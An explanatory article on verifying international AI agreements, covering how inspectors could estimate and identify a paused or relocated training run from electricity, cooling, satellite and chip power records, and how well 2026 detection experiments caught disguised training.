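# What evidence a paused or relocated AI training run leaves in a data center

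## What is an inspector looking for after a training run has stopped or moved?

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. It takes place in a data center, a building full of servers with its own power supply and cooling. The largest models occupy thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Researchers have proposed international agreements to limit such runs, and many of the proposals would send inspectors into data centers to check. Inspectors usually give some notice, so by the time they arrive, the machines may be idle or busy with permitted work, and the half-trained model may be stored on a disk or still training in another building. Inspectors then have to rely on what the run left behind: electricity bills, job records, network logs, files, and counters inside the chips.

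Two parties matter throughout. The operator is the company or state that runs the data center and may want to hide a run. The inspector is the outside party that checks whether the operator kept to the agreement. (Much of the literature borrows the terms "Prover" and "Verifier" from computer security for roughly the same pair.)

### Why limit training, and what each side wants

The case for limiting the size of training runs is that larger runs tend to produce riskier models. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use size as a proxy for danger and note that the EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order do the same. They also acknowledge that the proxy is imprecise and likely to become less reliable. Better algorithms let smaller runs reach the same ability, and some of the danger comes from what developers do with a model after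 its main training.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect governments to hesitate to accept limits on AI if they cannot verify that their rivals keep to the same limits, because one-sided restraint could leave them weaker.

The wording of the limit affects what an inspector has to prove. An agreement can set its threshold as a total amount of computing, in FLOP (floating-point operations, the elementary steps of arithmetic), or as a processing speed, in FLOP per second (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). An inspector can check a speed limit by counting the chips in the building, whether or not they are running. A limit on the total depends on what the chips have already done, and a run that pauses and resumes keeps adding to that total. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) also distinguishes schemes that would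 allow monitored chips to do only inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, from schemes that would allow training within agreed bounds. Showing that substantial training took place may be enough under an inference-only rule, but if some training is allowed, the inspector also needs to measure how much took place.

An operator who has broken the agreement wants the inspector to find nothing, but even one who has kept it has good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting the model, the training methods, customers' data and, for military users, the location of the chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They are fairly optimistic about human inspectors, since a person walking through a data center sees the layout, hardware and cabling but almost nothing of what the chips compute.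 Operators can accept such a visit more easily, but it won't show much about whether they have complied. The inspector also has to ask for records, which can reveal far more about the operator's business.

It is also much harder for honest operators to show that a run did not happen than to show that one did. Harack and colleagues see a partial solution in the finite number of chips. The more of the chips' time an operator can account for, the less remains for hidden work. This time is usually measured in chip-hours, with one chip-hour being one chip in use for one hour.

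### How a large run works

These chips are accelerators, designed for the arithmetic of AI. Data-center GPUs (graphics processing units) are the best-known example. A model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model may have a trillion parameters, too many for one accelerator, so each accelerator in a group holds part of the model. A large run uses many such groups in parallel.

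Training proceeds in steps. In each step, every group runs the model on its own batch of examples, measures the error, and works out how the parameters should change to reduce it. The groups then synchronize by exchanging their proposed changes over the network, combining them, and applying the result, so they all begin the next step with the same model. A run repeats this cycle many thousands of times. Since no group can get far ahead of the others, the whole cluster tends to work in unison, with power draw rising and falling and network traffic coming in bursts, in a rhythm called the step cadence.

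Inference does not need synchronization on that scale, because one group of accelerators can answer a request on its own. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose that an agreement could confine accelerators to pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links out of it. The pods could still serve text to users but could not exchange training updates quickly enough to take part in a large run.

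The run also periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model in training and the working state the software needs to continue. Developers do this mainly because hardware fails, which happens often in a cluster of thousands of accelerators. Checkpoints also let an operator stop a run with almost any amount of notice, losing only the work done since the last checkpoint. The run can resume later on the same machines, or elsewhere once the checkpoint, training data and software are in place.

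Other systems keep records routinely. A scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, records who used what, and when. Servers, power equipment and cooling equipment automatically report measurements, called telemetry, while running. Outside the building, the electricity supplier reads its own meter.

### Monitoring a run and examining it afterwards

Most technical research on verification is about live monitoring, in which the inspector's own instruments measure the chips while they run. The inspector decides in advance what to measure and how often, and can protect the instruments from interference. Results can come quickly. For example, the test in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) catches most disguised training runs within a day.

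An inspector who arrives afterwards has to rely on traces, which are any records or physical changes that a run leaves and that someone can examine later. Most traces exist for another purpose, such as billing, maintenance or debugging, and are only as good as that purpose requires. Hourly power readings, for example, are adequate for billing but can't show a cycle that lasts seconds. Many logs are also deleted on a schedule, with no intent to hide anything.

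The operator may also have carried out a cleanup, deliberately deleting or altering traces before the inspection. How much it can change depends on who holds the trace. An operator can edit its own scheduler's database, but it has less power over an outside copy, which is a record of the same events held by someone it does not control, such as a utility. (If the operator is a state, the utility may not be independent of it.) Persistent counters, which are running totals inside a device that survive restarts and power loss, fall somewhere in between. The device sits in the operator's building, but the manufacturer usually designed the counter and the software that updates it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets out two checks for live evidence that also apply to old records: whether the operator could have tampered with the evidence, and whether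 the operator's claims are consistent and accurate.

Examining a data center afterwards matters in practice because the instruments for live monitoring are mostly not in place. According to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), a summary by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, the tools are not ready to deploy, so a treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. If a run starts and stops between two visits, the inspector will have only the traces it left.

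### Three findings

To show that a particular party carried out a large training run in a data center, an inspector needs evidence of how much computing was done there, what kind it was, and whose it was. Evidence for one of these may do very little to establish the other two.

The amount of computation is probably the easiest to support, because electricity use, waste heat and chip-hours all grow with the work done. But thousands of accelerators that ran for two months could have been training a model, answering users' requests or simulating the weather. Harack and colleagues describe computation as "universal and fungible", meaning that general-purpose hardware can perform almost any calculation, so the size of a data center, and even the type of chips in it, reveals little about what it is used for.

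To show that the work was training, the inspector needs evidence of how it was structured, such as a single job that held thousands of accelerators for weeks, a regular rhythm of training steps in stored measurements, or a series of checkpoints on disk. Even strong evidence of this kind may not establish how much training took place. For example, a checkpoint shows that somebody trained a model, but not, by itself, whether the training happened in this building or how long it took.

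The inspector may also need to find out whose run it was, because many data centers rent their machines to others. Baker and colleagues list attribution among the broader challenges for verification, including whether the cloud provider or its customer is to blame for a violation and whether a government stood behind a company's breach. Power and temperature readings are almost useless for this. The inspector needs accounts, contracts, payments and access records, and perhaps staff testimony. Baker and colleagues suggest that reporting duties could help. A provider or host government can reasonably be expected to notice a violation before an international inspector does, so its failure to report one would suggest complicity.

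A move makes all three findings harder to establish, because the inspector must also show that the computing at the two sites was part of the same run. Otherwise each site can appear to have hosted a separate, smaller run.

The inspector can settle some questions after the first visit. For ambiguous results, Baker and colleagues propose increasingly forceful responses, from a request for clarification and a focused investigation up to a demand to switch clusters off while the investigation continues. A large amount of unexplained computing would justify the early steps even if the inspector did not know its purpose.

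### An example run

A hypothetical run helps quantify the traces. It trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20,000 accelerators for 60 days before the pause. Each accelerator accounts for 1.4 kW of power, including its share of cooling, and has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Utilization, the fraction of that peak used for useful training arithmetic, is 40%.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
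|---|---|---|
| Accelerator time | 20,000 × 60 days × 24 hours | 28.8 million chip-hours |
| Power | 20,000 × 1.4 kW | 28 MW |
| Energy | 28 MW × 1,440 hours | 40.3 GWh |
| Useful speed | 20,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 | 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| Total computing | 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s × 5.18 million seconds | about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The utilization figure is slightly conservative. Baker and colleagues write that developers commonly reach around 50% in training. At that rate, the same machines would perform 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP over the same 60 days. An inspector who knows only the chip-hours must therefore allow for a fair margin of error in the total.

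The example is probably a large run that is well below the 2026 frontier, though leading developers publish few figures for their 2026 runs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful models of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the example's compute. Baker and colleagues describe frontier development in early 2025 as already close to using hundreds of thousands of chips, and growing, so the example has perhaps a tenth of the accelerators of a leading project of that time. A frontier run would use more electricity and chip-hours, and would generally be harder to hide.

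The example could end in two ways. The operator might pause the run in place, leaving the accelerators idle or switched to inference. All the evidence the run left is then in that building or with its suppliers. Or the operator might copy the latest checkpoint to another site and continue there. The original site then holds traces of 60 days of training but no finished model, and the new site has a run that started from a model already well into training.

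Moving a run matters most where the agreement limits total computing. Suppose the limit is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the example run is still below it when paused. A cluster of the same size at the second site would take the run past the limit after a little over twelve days, having done only about 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP itself. Neither site alone would then hold evidence of a violation. The operator could also split the work among more, smaller clusters. Scher and Thiergart worry that advances in distributed training, in which separate data centers act as one, will let clusters of around 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. Four such clusters would have as many chips as the example.

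### What verification studies expect from inspections and records

In the general studies of AI verification, physical inspectors have a fairly modest job, mostly checking hardware. Scher and Thiergart would have them count accelerators, compare the count with a registry and set up cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. Harack and colleagues would use inspectors to confirm that all the hardware in a data center complies with the agreement, to recheck parts of it after maintenance or when the other side raises a challenge, and to make random visits if some checks on chip activity can only take place on site. They consider frequent, full inspection infeasible because the world already has millions of AI chips. Baker and colleagues class visits in search of hidden clusters as merely supplementary, but they envisage inspectors reading power sensor logs on site under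 the operator's supervision, a practice they take from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

The inspector relies more on records, through what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The operator declares what its accelerators did. The inspector tests the declarations, for instance by re-running randomly chosen pieces of the declared work on trusted machines, and then checks whether the declared work accounts for all the work the accelerators performed. If too few chip-hours remain unexplained to make up a forbidden run, the operator has shown compliance. The example run would appear in these accounts as a gap of 28.8 million chip-hours, or as false entries of about that size. Baker and colleagues treat undeclared use of a declared cluster as a separate problem from the search for secret data centers. A hidden run that pauses before an inspection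 is one example of such undeclared use.

The oldest of these studies is a survey of ten verification methods by Wasil and colleagues. Their list of things to inspect at a data center includes "training run evidence", meaning records and transcripts of large-scale training, as well as activity logs from the chips. They also suggest that an inspector could estimate FLOP from a facility's energy use, though perhaps only well enough to detect large violations. They caution that operators might doctor the logs, and that inspections could probably detect unauthorized runs only if the agreement had already required chips that keep activity logs.

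Harack and colleagues consider some delay between an activity and its verification acceptable, and even useful to an operator with secrets to protect. In their method, the operator hands over a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters computed from its data, while the work is under way. The string does not disclose the data, but if the operator reveals the data later, the inspector can confirm that nobody has changed it. This would make later inspection far more reliable, provided the commitments date from the time of the run. The main proposals in the other three studies depend on similar preparation, in the form of chip logs, activity registries or sensors. An inspector who reaches an unprepared data center after the run has stopped has only the records that the operator and its suppliers kept for their own reasons.

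## How much computing can be read from electricity and cooling records?

Nearly all the electricity that accelerators use leaves the building as heat, so a large run affects both the power and cooling records. The power records are usually more valuable because a utility or grid operator often holds a separate copy. An inspector can use both sets of records to put a reasonable upper limit on the computing done at a site.

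### Records from the grid to the hall

The main records differ in how often readings are taken and who keeps them. In the table below, the retention periods for utilities are US federal minimums, and the reading intervals are typical values that vary between sites.

| Record | Usual interval | Who holds it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility meter | 15 minutes to 1 hour | Utility, often also the grid operator | At least 1 year |
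| Substation and grid-operator data | Seconds to minutes | Utility and grid operator | Logs at least 3 years; detailed recordings vary by site |
| On-site generator records | Hours to months | Operator, fuel supplier, environmental regulator | Depends on the permit |
| Power-distribution meters | Seconds to minutes | Operator | Usually the operator's choice |
| Building-management system | Seconds to minutes | Operator | Usually the operator's choice |

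A large customer's utility meter adds up energy use over fixed intervals. ERCOT (2024), which runs most of the Texas grid, uses 15-minute intervals for the meters it reads itself. It collects those readings automatically, receives other billing data from local utilities, and archives both. Before billing, it corrects errors and estimates missing values, so an inspector should ask for the raw readings as well as the final ones.

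The US minimum retention periods appear in eCFR's *Preservation of Records of Public Utilities and Licensees*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. The closest item to interval data is demand-meter records, which utilities must keep for one year. Revenue summaries last five years, but they group customers by class of service and would not normally show what one data center used. An inspector who arrives 18 months after a run may therefore find that the utility has legally discarded the detailed readings. A utility that loses records early has to report the loss within 90 days of discovering it, and one involved in a government proceeding must keep everything relevant to it. If an inspection counted as such a proceeding, opening it promptly could save data that would otherwise expire. (The rules cover utilities under federal jurisdiction, which excludes most of those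 in Texas.)

Grid operators need faster data than billing requires, because a large data center can change its demand by hundreds of megawatts within seconds. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the continent's grid. Its voluntary guideline, *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), recommends that large customers supply real-time measurements of power and voltage, demand forecasts from five minutes to seven days ahead, and reports of planned and forced outages. The forecasts could be as useful to an inspector as the measurements. If a data center forecast a steady week and then cut its demand by 28 MW the day after inspectors announced a visit, the grid operator would have records of both the forecast and the drop.

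The following month, in its alert *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), NERC asked transmission owners to install recorders at computing sites. These would run continuously at low resolution and switch to high resolution when triggered by a disturbance, with sampling rates and retention periods that differ from site to site. NERC also asked grid planners to collect each facility's split between computing and cooling load and its declared use, including the shares of AI training and inference. Grid companies had to report back to NERC by August 2026, but they face no penalty for not carrying out the actions.

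Size thresholds may leave some sites out. NERC has proposed registering computing loads of 20 MW or more, which would include the 28 MW example run. *Large Load Development*, from Texas RE, the regional reliability body for Texas, reports that the first round of comments on that proposal was still under review as of July 2026. ERCOT's draft rules for large loads set a threshold of 75 MW per site, so a building that held only the example run would fall below it. Ordinary utility logs have no such threshold. Under the federal schedule in eCFR, utilities keep substation logs and the system operator's daily logs for three years.

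Some data centers generate part or all of their own power, usually with gas turbines. Their computing then leaves evidence in records of fuel deliveries, running hours and any emissions data the environmental permit requires. The fuel supplier's meter provides a separate record of the gas delivered, and the eCFR retention schedule for natural gas companies also covers demand-meter records. Generating 40.3 GWh with turbines that are 35% efficient would take around 11 million cubic meters of gas and release more than 20,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An operator could hardly explain that much fuel as routine testing of backup generators.

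Inside the building, all the meters belong to the operator. Meters on backup power supplies, distribution panels and sometimes individual racks can show where the power went, which the utility's meter cannot. The building-management system, the software that runs the cooling plant, logs water flow, temperatures and the operation of pumps, chillers and fans. The federal retention rules for utilities do not cover their customers. Operators tend to keep these logs for as long as maintenance staff find them useful, and many systems average or overwrite old readings to save space.

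### From energy to computing

Converting energy into computing takes two steps. The inspector first divides the energy by the power that each accelerator needs, including its share of cooling:

40.3 GWh ÷ 1.4 kW = 28.8 million chip-hours

The second step multiplies this by the accelerator's useful speed, which is its peak speed times utilization. The result matches the example's total of about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

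The meter gives only the energy used. The inspector has to get the power per accelerator and its peak speed from a hardware inventory, and usually has to assume the utilization. The estimate of computing is quite sensitive to all of these.

| Assumption changed | Computing from 40.3 GWh |
|---|---|
| None | 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Utilization of 30% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Utilization of 50% | 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
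| Cooling overhead of 1.1 | 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Cooling overhead of 1.5 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Chips 2.7 times as efficient | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Power readings are a poor guide to utilization because accelerators still draw a lot of power while waiting for data. In the model of training in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, power above the fixed overhead falls by only about 30% while the accelerators synchronize. A badly organized run can therefore use nearly as much electricity as an efficient one while doing much less computation.

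Cooling overhead is the ratio of a site's total energy use to the energy its computing equipment uses. The table assumes that the example's 1.4 kW is 1.17 kW for the equipment multiplied by an overhead of 1.2. The ratio depends on the building's design and rises in hot weather, so an annual average could be slightly too low for a summer run. If grid planners collect the split between computing and cooling load, as NERC asks, an inspector could get a figure from them, although the operator would have supplied it.

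Chip efficiency can matter more than either. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data center in Nebraska has the computing power of 199,000 Nvidia H100s, a common accelerator in recent years, and that its computing equipment has a power capacity of 237 MW. It projects the equivalent of 904,000 H100s on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. The power needed for one H100's worth of computing, excluding cooling, would fall from 1.19 kW to 0.44 kW, which gives the factor of 2.7 in the table. The site already has four generations or variants of Google's chips, so an inspector there would need to know which of them had done the work. The number format also matters, because an H100's peak speed roughly doubles when it switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic.

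To get an upper bound, the inspector should choose the assumptions that allow the most computing. With utilization of 50% and a cooling overhead of 1.1, the example's 40.3 GWh would be enough for about 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the agreement set its limit at 5 × 10²⁵, the operator could not prove compliance with electricity bills alone, even though the run had stayed below the limit. If the limit were 10²⁶, the same bills would rule out a violation at that site, provided that the inspector knew which chips were there and that no power had bypassed the meter. For a run that moved, the inspector would have to add up the energy used at both sites.

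This reasoning can rule out a large training run but cannot prove that one took place, since other work could have used the same energy. Scher and Thiergart expect that it would be difficult to tell workloads apart by power consumption if a well-resourced state were trying to disguise them. Readings taken every 15 minutes don't help distinguish workloads, because detecting the rhythm of training steps takes at least two samples a second.

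### What a pause looks like in 15-minute data

The example run adds 7 MWh to each of 5,760 consecutive 15-minute readings. If the operator stops it and turns off the machines, the readings drop by that amount within one or two intervals. If the rest of the site's electricity use is steady, an inspector can sometimes work out the minute the run stopped. For example, a run that stops six minutes into an interval adds 2.8 MWh to that reading instead of 7.

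Demand falls by the full 28 MW only if the machines are off, since idle servers and their cooling still draw power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* assigns each accelerator a fixed overhead of 250 W and up to 850 W more. On those figures, leaving the machines idle would lower the example's demand by about 21 MW, and switching them to inference would lower it by about 9 MW. The inference figure is especially uncertain because the paper assumes that inference draws about half of the 850 W on average. A busy inference service could draw considerably more, which would make the fall smaller.

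A fall in power use is also harder to detect at a larger site. A fall of 28 MW would be obvious at a data center that normally draws 40 MW. On a 300 MW campus, a fall of 9 MW is only 3% of the total, and ordinary changes in cooling or customer demand could easily hide it.

Even a large, sudden fall in grid demand may have an innocent cause. Operators shut down halls for maintenance, and grid operators sometimes ask large customers to reduce demand when supply is short. Data centers also switch to backup power on their own when a fault disturbs the grid's voltage. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* describes one such event in July 2024, when about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. Henry's *Large Load Risk* describes a larger one on July 22, 2026, when data centers in Northern Virginia took roughly 3,000 MW off the grid after a transmission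 line fault. Both would show clearly in 15-minute data. Backup power is meant to keep the computers running through such events, so a fall at the grid meter does not prove that the computing stopped.

Falling demand for inference tends to produce a more gradual decline, over hours or days. But an operator can redirect users' requests to another site all at once, which would look much more like a pause.

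The inspector can check most of these explanations against outside records. A grid operator's logs should include any request to reduce demand, and a voltage disturbance would probably have affected neighboring data centers at the same time. Planned maintenance may have left an advance notice to the grid operator and invoices from contractors. Most grid events end within hours, so they are less likely to explain a longer drop. If demand fell shortly after the data center's operator learned of the inspection and stayed low until the inspectors left, and no outside record explains why, the inspector would have good reason to ask what had stopped, though it might not have been training.

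### Substitute load, batteries and on-site power

An operator could prevent the fall in power use by giving the machines other work after the pause. The inspector would then lose both the date of the pause and the hint that something had stopped just before the visit. But the other work would not change the 60 days of readings that the utility already has, so the upper limit on computing for that period would stay the same.

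Batteries can spread a fall in power draw over minutes or hours, but they cannot hide weeks of consumption. The example run uses 672 MWh a day, so a 100 MWh battery could power it for only about three and a half hours. The battery then has to recharge, and if it recharges from the grid, the utility's meter records that energy plus losses.

On-site generation is a more serious problem, because energy from a generator behind the meter never appears in the utility's readings. Netting, in which a grid operator subtracts a site's consumption from its generation, can also hide that consumption from the billing data. ERCOT allows this in certain configurations and bills or pays the site for the difference. If a 100 MW power plant supplied the example run, the billing data would show a 72 MW generator and no sign of a data center. NERC warns grid planners of a related problem, that a site's net demand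 is unpredictable when it switches between the grid and its own supply. Wasil and colleagues list placing a data center inside a power plant as one way to evade energy monitoring. An inspector at such a site would need the fuel records and any separate meter readings of generation and consumption.

Some readings in a utility's files also come from the site owner's sensors. At certain battery sites, ERCOT lets the owner calculate the auxiliary equipment's power use and send that figure to the utility's meter. An officer of the company must vouch for the method every year, and an independent engineer must confirm that it does not understate the load. An inspector should find out where a utility's numbers came from before treating its record as independent of the owner.

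### Heat as a second measurement

Cooling records let an inspector check the electricity figure without an electricity meter. The heat a water loop carries away depends on how fast the water flows and how much it warms up. The example's computing equipment produces about 23 MW of heat. If the cooling water warms by 10 °C as it passes through the hall, removing that heat takes about 560 liters of water per second.

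An inspector who has the flow and temperature logs can work backward to the heat removed during each hour of the suspected run. If the logs show 23 MW of heat but the utility billed for only 10 MW, some of the power must have come from another source. The check is therefore most useful where the operator has its own generators.

Cooling records are only a partly independent check on electricity records, because the operator usually controls both the cooling logs and the power meters inside the building. Altering the cooling logs convincingly would take a lot of work, since pump speeds, chiller power and water temperatures would all have to agree with one another and with the weather. Deleting them would be much easier. The halls cool down within hours once the computing stops, so an inspector who arrives later can't use the heat itself as evidence.

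Water bills are a rougher check. Cooling towers remove heat by evaporating water, at roughly one liter for every 0.67 kWh. If the example run relied on them entirely, it would evaporate about 50 million liters in 60 days, and a municipal supplier would probably have its own record of the delivery. But many newer sites use very little water because they recirculate it in closed loops and cool it with outside air, so low water use is weak evidence that a site was idle.

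### What satellite and thermal images can add

Satellite images can come from companies and agencies with no connection to the operator, but they help only if a satellite photographed the site at the right time. Ordinary optical images mostly show a data center's capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts count the cooling units and the fans on each unit, then use a model to estimate the power capacity of the computing equipment. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, this method produced a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW for xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, against a published figure of 300 MW. That range is about ten times as wide as the example run's entire demand. The Federation considers optical images better suited to tracking construction than activity, because a finished data center looks much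 the same from above whether or not it is busy.

Aerial and satellite images can help account for on-site generation. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but photographs taken from an airplane showed 35 there by April 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation notes that satellite images could also have been used to count them. A turbine count indicates how much power a site could have produced without the grid, and so how far its electricity bills might understate its consumption.

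Thermal images come closer to showing activity. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging promising for finding concealed data centers because large amounts of waste heat are hard to hide, although an operator might release the heat into a large body of water. Friedland (2025), at the University of Wisconsin, has been exploring whether the thermal sensor on Landsat 8, a US government satellite, can measure the heat of data centers, using a site in Atlanta as an example. Landsat's archive is free and goes back years, so an inspector could use it without having planned ahead. But the satellite passes over a given place only every 16 days, and its thermal sensor resolves details of about 100 meters. The example run would have coincided with three or four passes, and clouds might have obscured some of them.

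Commercial satellites produce much sharper images. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a 3.5-meter-resolution image of a 700 MW cryptocurrency mine in Texas, which the company SatVu released in December 2025. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) adds that heat was visible at the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards. SatVu, which sells such data, says the image shows operational activity. However, the mine uses 25 times as much power as the example run, and such an image exists only if someone arranged for the satellite to take it.

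Archived thermal images of an already suspected data center might show hot cooling equipment on a date during the alleged run and much cooler equipment on a date after it. This would support the timing of a pause if the weather was similar on both days. Estimating power use in megawatts from the images would be considerably harder, because sunlight, wind and roofing materials also affect the temperatures a satellite measures.

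## Can stored measurements tell training from other work?

Electricity and cooling records can set bounds on estimates of how much computing a site did, but they don't show what the computing was for. More frequent measurements can often distinguish training from inference, because the two load the hardware in different patterns. Three experiments published in 2026 did this with high accuracy, though only in simulations or on small numbers of chips. The same methods would work on a run that ended months ago if suitable measurements had been stored, but most data centers probably don't keep them.

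### Why training and inference look different

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In inference, the model only makes a forward pass, from input to output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, and an optimizer update, which changes the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, therefore estimate that training on a token takes about three times as much energy as inference on it. That ratio alone is little help to an inspector who doesn't know how many tokens the chips processed, since inference on three times as many tokens would use about the same energy.

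The rise and fall of power with each training step is more informative. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes rack power supplies that smooth out these swings, describes a job on 50,000 GPUs that might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating, an 80% drop. The simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* show a much smaller dip of 30%. Based on these figures, the example run's power draw would swing by between 5 and 11 MW in every step.

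Inference servers mostly work independently, so a rise in one server's power use tends to offset a fall in another's. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues expect smaller swings from inference because fewer servers work in step (*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, 2026). The serving software also adds and removes requests each time the model produces a token, which prevents a steady rhythm.

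Average utilization is much weaker evidence of training. Of the 286 non-training configurations that Rahman and Tajdari checked, 101 had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training. Scher and Thiergart expect that an operator could disguise a run's utilization by making the run less efficient, at an extra cost of perhaps 20%.

### Tracking the step cadence in a facility's power

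The time between training steps varies because each step has to wait for the slowest accelerator. An overheating chip or a congested network link can therefore slow the whole run for seconds to hours. A test for one fixed frequency tends to miss a rhythm that changes this way. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* instead uses a Viterbi tracker, a method engineers first developed to follow the sound of a moving vessel in sonar recordings.

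The tracker works on five minutes of power readings at a time:

1. It subtracts the average power and cuts the readings into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the previous one by half.
2. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power oscillates at each of 23 evenly spaced frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, or roughly one cycle every 3.3 seconds to one every 0.6 seconds.
3. It divides each strength by the median for that frame and takes the logarithm. The result, L, is around zero for ordinary fluctuations and large for a rhythm that stands out.
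4. It picks one frequency in each frame so as to form the path with the highest score, V.

The score is:

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

Here N is the number of frames and kⱼ is the position of the chosen frequency in frame j, counted from 1 to 23. The first sum is larger when the path follows strong oscillations. The second penalizes jumps between frequencies by λ per position, and the researchers set λ to 1. If a rhythm drifts by five positions over the five minutes and is 7.4 times as strong as the median in all 36 frames, so that L is 2, its score is (72 − 5)/36, or about 1.9. Random fluctuations can also be strong in individual frames, but a path has to jump between frequencies to connect them, which keeps its score low. In the paper's illustration, a trace of pure inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

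The researchers had no measurements from a real facility with many accelerators, so they tested the tracker on simulated power. They took their model of training from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), Ko and Zhu's study of grid stability. They added a slow drift in the cadence to that model. They had to build the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real measurements.

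At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the tracker detected every unconcealed run when the cadence drifted moderately and 96% of them at the largest drift tested. A standard fixed-frequency test detected 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift. The tracker needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, it detected only 33% of runs. Two readings a second are enough only if the meter does not filter out faster oscillations before sampling. A meter with a sharp filter that does so would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band.

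The researchers also tried eight ways an operator might disguise the rhythm. Most hid very little from the tracker, and some slowed training severely. The exception was making the steps highly irregular, which hid up to 73% of five-minute windows. But weak evidence can add up over a longer record. The researchers compared each window of a 24-hour trace with windows from simulated facilities without a large run, then multiplied the evidence from successive windows. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run, this test caught 87% of the runs that used the strongest disguise. For nearly all the rest, the evidence did not grow over time, so the test would probably have missed them even with 60 days of stored readings.

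Irregular steps also make training less efficient. In a test with a small model, the strongest disguise required 93% more computing to reach the same result. With the same increase, the example run would take about 116 days instead of 60 and use 78 GWh instead of 40.3. Hiding the cadence this way would therefore leave a considerably larger trace in the utility's billing data. The test model had only 30 million parameters, so the increase for a trillion-parameter model is uncertain.

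The run's share of the site's power also matters. In most of the simulations, the large run used 90% of the AI workload's power. The tracker still raised an alarm every time when that share fell to 20%, which is the share the example run would have on a campus with 140 MW of AI work. But the remaining power in that test went to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, which may have helped trigger the alarms. A run could be harder to detect if a busy inference service used the remaining power instead.

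### Measurements closer to the chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used real hardware, but only one accelerator, an Nvidia H200. They clamped a current probe around its power cables and made 1,610 five-second recordings at 10 million readings a second. Of these, 930 were of ordinary work, covering 17 AI models and 25 non-AI tasks, and 680 were of training disguised as inference.

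The classifier labeled 97% of the ordinary recordings correctly as training, inference or non-AI work, even for models it had not been trained on. The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training. The chip's power dips briefly during this phase because memory speed limits it more than arithmetic does. The classifier's accuracy was still about 95% when the sampling rate was cut from 10 million readings a second to 38,000.

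For three of the four disguises, the classifier caught at least 99% of recordings once it had learned from examples of the others. The fourth disguise used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to a finished model, and hid this training among large amounts of inference. The classifier caught 48 to 88% of these recordings, or at least 98% with an extra rule based on the optimizer's power dip. This weakness may matter less for limits on large runs, because a developer generally can't build a large new model through LoRA alone. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%.

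Two features of the experiment probably made the task easier. The inference recordings covered only prompt processing and left out token generation, which loads a chip differently. Every training recording was also long enough to contain at least one optimizer update. If a step took 12 seconds, a five-second recording would miss the update more often than not.

Nvidia's GPUs already report their power draw, temperature, memory use, utilization, clock speeds and data traffic to the host computer, so Rahman and Tajdari needed no extra instruments. They collected nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to current data-center accelerators. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

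They then alternated between inventing disguises and retraining the classifier for five rounds. In the last round, the evader could study the previous classifier's inner workings. The retrained classifier caught 43 to 87% of these disguised workloads when it had not been trained on the particular method, and all of them when it had. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised jobs that used several GPUs, which is encouraging because a large run has to use many. But the largest test used eight GPUs in one server, so nobody yet knows how well this holds for thousands of GPUs spread across a network.

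| | Facility power | Current probe | Built-in readings |
|---|---|---|---|
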